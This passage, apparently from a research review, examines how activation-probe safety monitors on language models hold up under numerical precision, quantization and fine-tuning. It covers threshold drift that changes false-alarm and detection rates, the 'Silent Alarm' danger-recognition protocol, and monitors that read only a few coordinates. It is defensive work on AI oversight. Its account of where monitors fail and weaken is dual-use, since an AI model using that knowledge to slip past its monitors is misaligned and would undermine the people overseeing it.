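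Numerical precision rarely affects the classifications of probes that read the prompt. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on standardized activations from three models and varied the number format and batch size. At the last token of the prompt, 0.076 per cent of classifications changed. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8 per cent changed, mostly because rounding had led the model to write different words. Where the words matched, the rate stayed below 0.2 per cent. These probes detected spam and positive film reviews, but a safety monitor with more borderline cases could be less stable.

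One failure did come from large activations. The 16-bit format float16 cannot store numbers above 65,504, and Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded this limit at three of the four depths Khatri measured, becoming invalid values that no probe can use. The format bfloat16 has a far greater range but stores fewer digits. Near 9,000, about the size of the largest activation in Qwen2.5-7B, its values are 64 apart, so rounding can move an outlier by up to 32. This error could dominate a distance computed from raw activations, but it would affect a standardized probe less if the outlier normally varies by more than the error.

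### Monitors on quantized and fine-tuned copies

Developers often train a probe on the full-precision model and then run a modified copy. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this directly on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the difference between dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound similar. Duan froze them and applied them to modified versions of the models:

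| Modification | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8- or 4-bit weights | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| 4-bit weights with GPTQ or AWQ | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a 4-bit model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization barely affected how well the probes ranked prompts, even in Qwen2.5-7B, which has a strong outlier dimension. But the probes read only the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where that outlier does not dominate, so the result may not hold for monitors that read every word of a request.

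After fine-tuning, the information was usually still there but had moved. Probes retrained on the modified model recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. Bakker and Louizos report that their angle monitor also degrades less than ordinary probes after such modifications.

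A high AUROC does not guarantee that the old threshold still works. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 1 per cent of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the monitor flags 15 per cent of harmless prompts, even though the ranking of prompts, and therefore the AUROC, has not changed.

Shire and Kim found shifts of this size in real updates. They kept the probes and thresholds fixed and replaced each model with a later release or a further-trained version. In 11 of 18 tests, the false alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half, while the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. When they replaced the base version of Mistral-7B with its chat version, false alarms rose from 1 to 15 per cent. Between two releases of the chat model, the share of harmful prompts flagged fell from 74 to 37 per cent.

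These tests did not include quantization, and Duan did not report false alarms at the old threshold, so a quantized copy could have the same problem. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts takes little work, and in the nine tests where Shire and Kim report it in detail, it brought false alarms back to within 4 per cent of the intended rate.

Outlier dimensions could cause such shifts even in a standardized probe. Suppose a coordinate averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10, and an update lowers its average to 950. This 5 per cent change equals five standard deviations, so with a weight of −0.26 it raises the probe's score by 1.3 for every prompt. Standardization keeps coordinates that vary a lot from dominating the score, but it magnifies small relative changes in coordinates that are large and nearly constant. Multiplying each coordinate's shift by its weight and dividing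 by its standard deviation would show how much of the total shift in the score comes from the outliers.

False alarms matter less when a probe is used as a first filter. In Cunningham and colleagues' trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the combined system flagged only 0.05 per cent. But the larger classifier never receives the harmful exchanges that the probe misses, so a threshold that has become too lenient is still dangerous.

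### Comparing danger recognition across quantization levels

A frozen probe can fail because the model no longer recognizes danger or because it represents danger differently. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that measures recognition without a frozen probe. The protocol estimates which words the model is ready to use at each layer just before the model replies. It calculates how small changes at that layer affect the final layer on average, then uses the result to convert the layer's activations into word scores.

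The protocol takes the 100 highest-scoring words at each layer and counts those on a fixed list of 170 words about danger, illegality and refusal. It adds up the counts over all layers. SafetyAUC is the probability that a random dangerous prompt gets a higher total than a random harmless one. The researchers used 313 dangerous prompts and 320 harmless ones with alarming wording, and a separate model judged whether the replies to the dangerous prompts were harmful. The 4-bit SafetyAUC values below follow from the reported changes:

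| Model | SafetyAUC at 16 bits | SafetyAUC at 4 bits | Harmful replies at 16 bits | Harmful replies at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

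Quantizing to 8 bits changed SafetyAUC by at most 0.011. At 4 bits, only the smallest model's recognition dropped noticeably, and it did not give more harmful replies. This measure of recognition does not reliably predict behaviour, and neither do readings along the refusal direction in quantized models. The high rate of harmful replies after extra safety training may partly reflect how the judge scores replies, because that model offers safe alternatives instead of plain refusals.

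Prosvirnin and colleagues also counted words that suggest willingness to comply. In three Qwen models, these words became relatively more common on dangerous prompts after quantization to 4 bits, and they call this the main vulnerability of quantized models. But none of the three gave more harmful replies. The words are also an ambiguous sign of compliance. Gemma used them more on dangerous prompts even though it refused 96 per cent of those prompts, probably because polite refusals contain such words too.

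The protocol is fairly insensitive to outliers that only change the scale of other coordinates, because the final normalization divides all word scores by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. However, the researchers recalculated the conversion into words for each quantized copy, so their results show that danger was still readable in most copies, but don't show that a monitor built for the original would read it correctly.

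### Watching only a few coordinates

Monitoring only a few coordinates would save almost no computation, even if they carried most of the safety signal. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. A probe on nine coordinates at one layer would need about 18 operations, but the full probe's computation is already negligible.

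Saving storage is a better reason to monitor only a few coordinates. One layer's activations for a million tokens take up about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, while nine coordinates take up 18 megabytes. Kramár and colleagues found that training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, largely because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. Storing only a few coordinates would make such training easier and let developers keep records for later audits.

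A probe that reads only a few coordinates is likely to be less accurate, because probes gain much of their power by adding up many weak signals. Suppose each of 4,096 independent coordinates differs between harmful and harmless prompts by 0.05 standard deviations. Together they separate the groups by 0.05 × √4,096 = 3.2 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.99. Nine of them give a separation of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.54. Nine coordinates would be enough if each differed by a full standard deviation, but most of the refusal direction is spread across many coordinates. Nine coordinates were nearly enough to steer Llama, but researchers chose them for their effect on the output, so that result doesn't show whether nine would be enough for a probe.

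A monitor that reads a short list of dimensions is less reliable over time if the model represents refusal in several ways, because fine-tuning can weaken the representation it reads and leave the others in place. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that removing one refusal direction did not fully undo the safety effects of steering, which suggests that other directions contribute. Fine-tuning can also degrade a full probe, but an error in one coordinate affects it less than it affects a monitor with only nine.

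The best coordinates may also differ between tokens, as the outliers do. A list chosen at the last token of the prompt might be useless for a monitor that runs on each token of the reply.

Even the method of choosing coordinates can favour outliers. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes probes that keep only the sparse autoencoder features with the largest average difference between the two classes. Applied to raw coordinates, this rule would pick the outlier in the earlier example, whose difference of 20 is due to chance, over the useful coordinate, which has a real difference of 4. Dividing each difference by the coordinate's standard deviation would correct this.

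Developers worried about outliers could instead drop those few coordinates from the probe and keep the rest. If the signal is spread across many dimensions, losing three coordinates of 4,096 would reduce accuracy very little. Testing this only requires training the same probe with and without those coordinates and checking both on the quantized copy.
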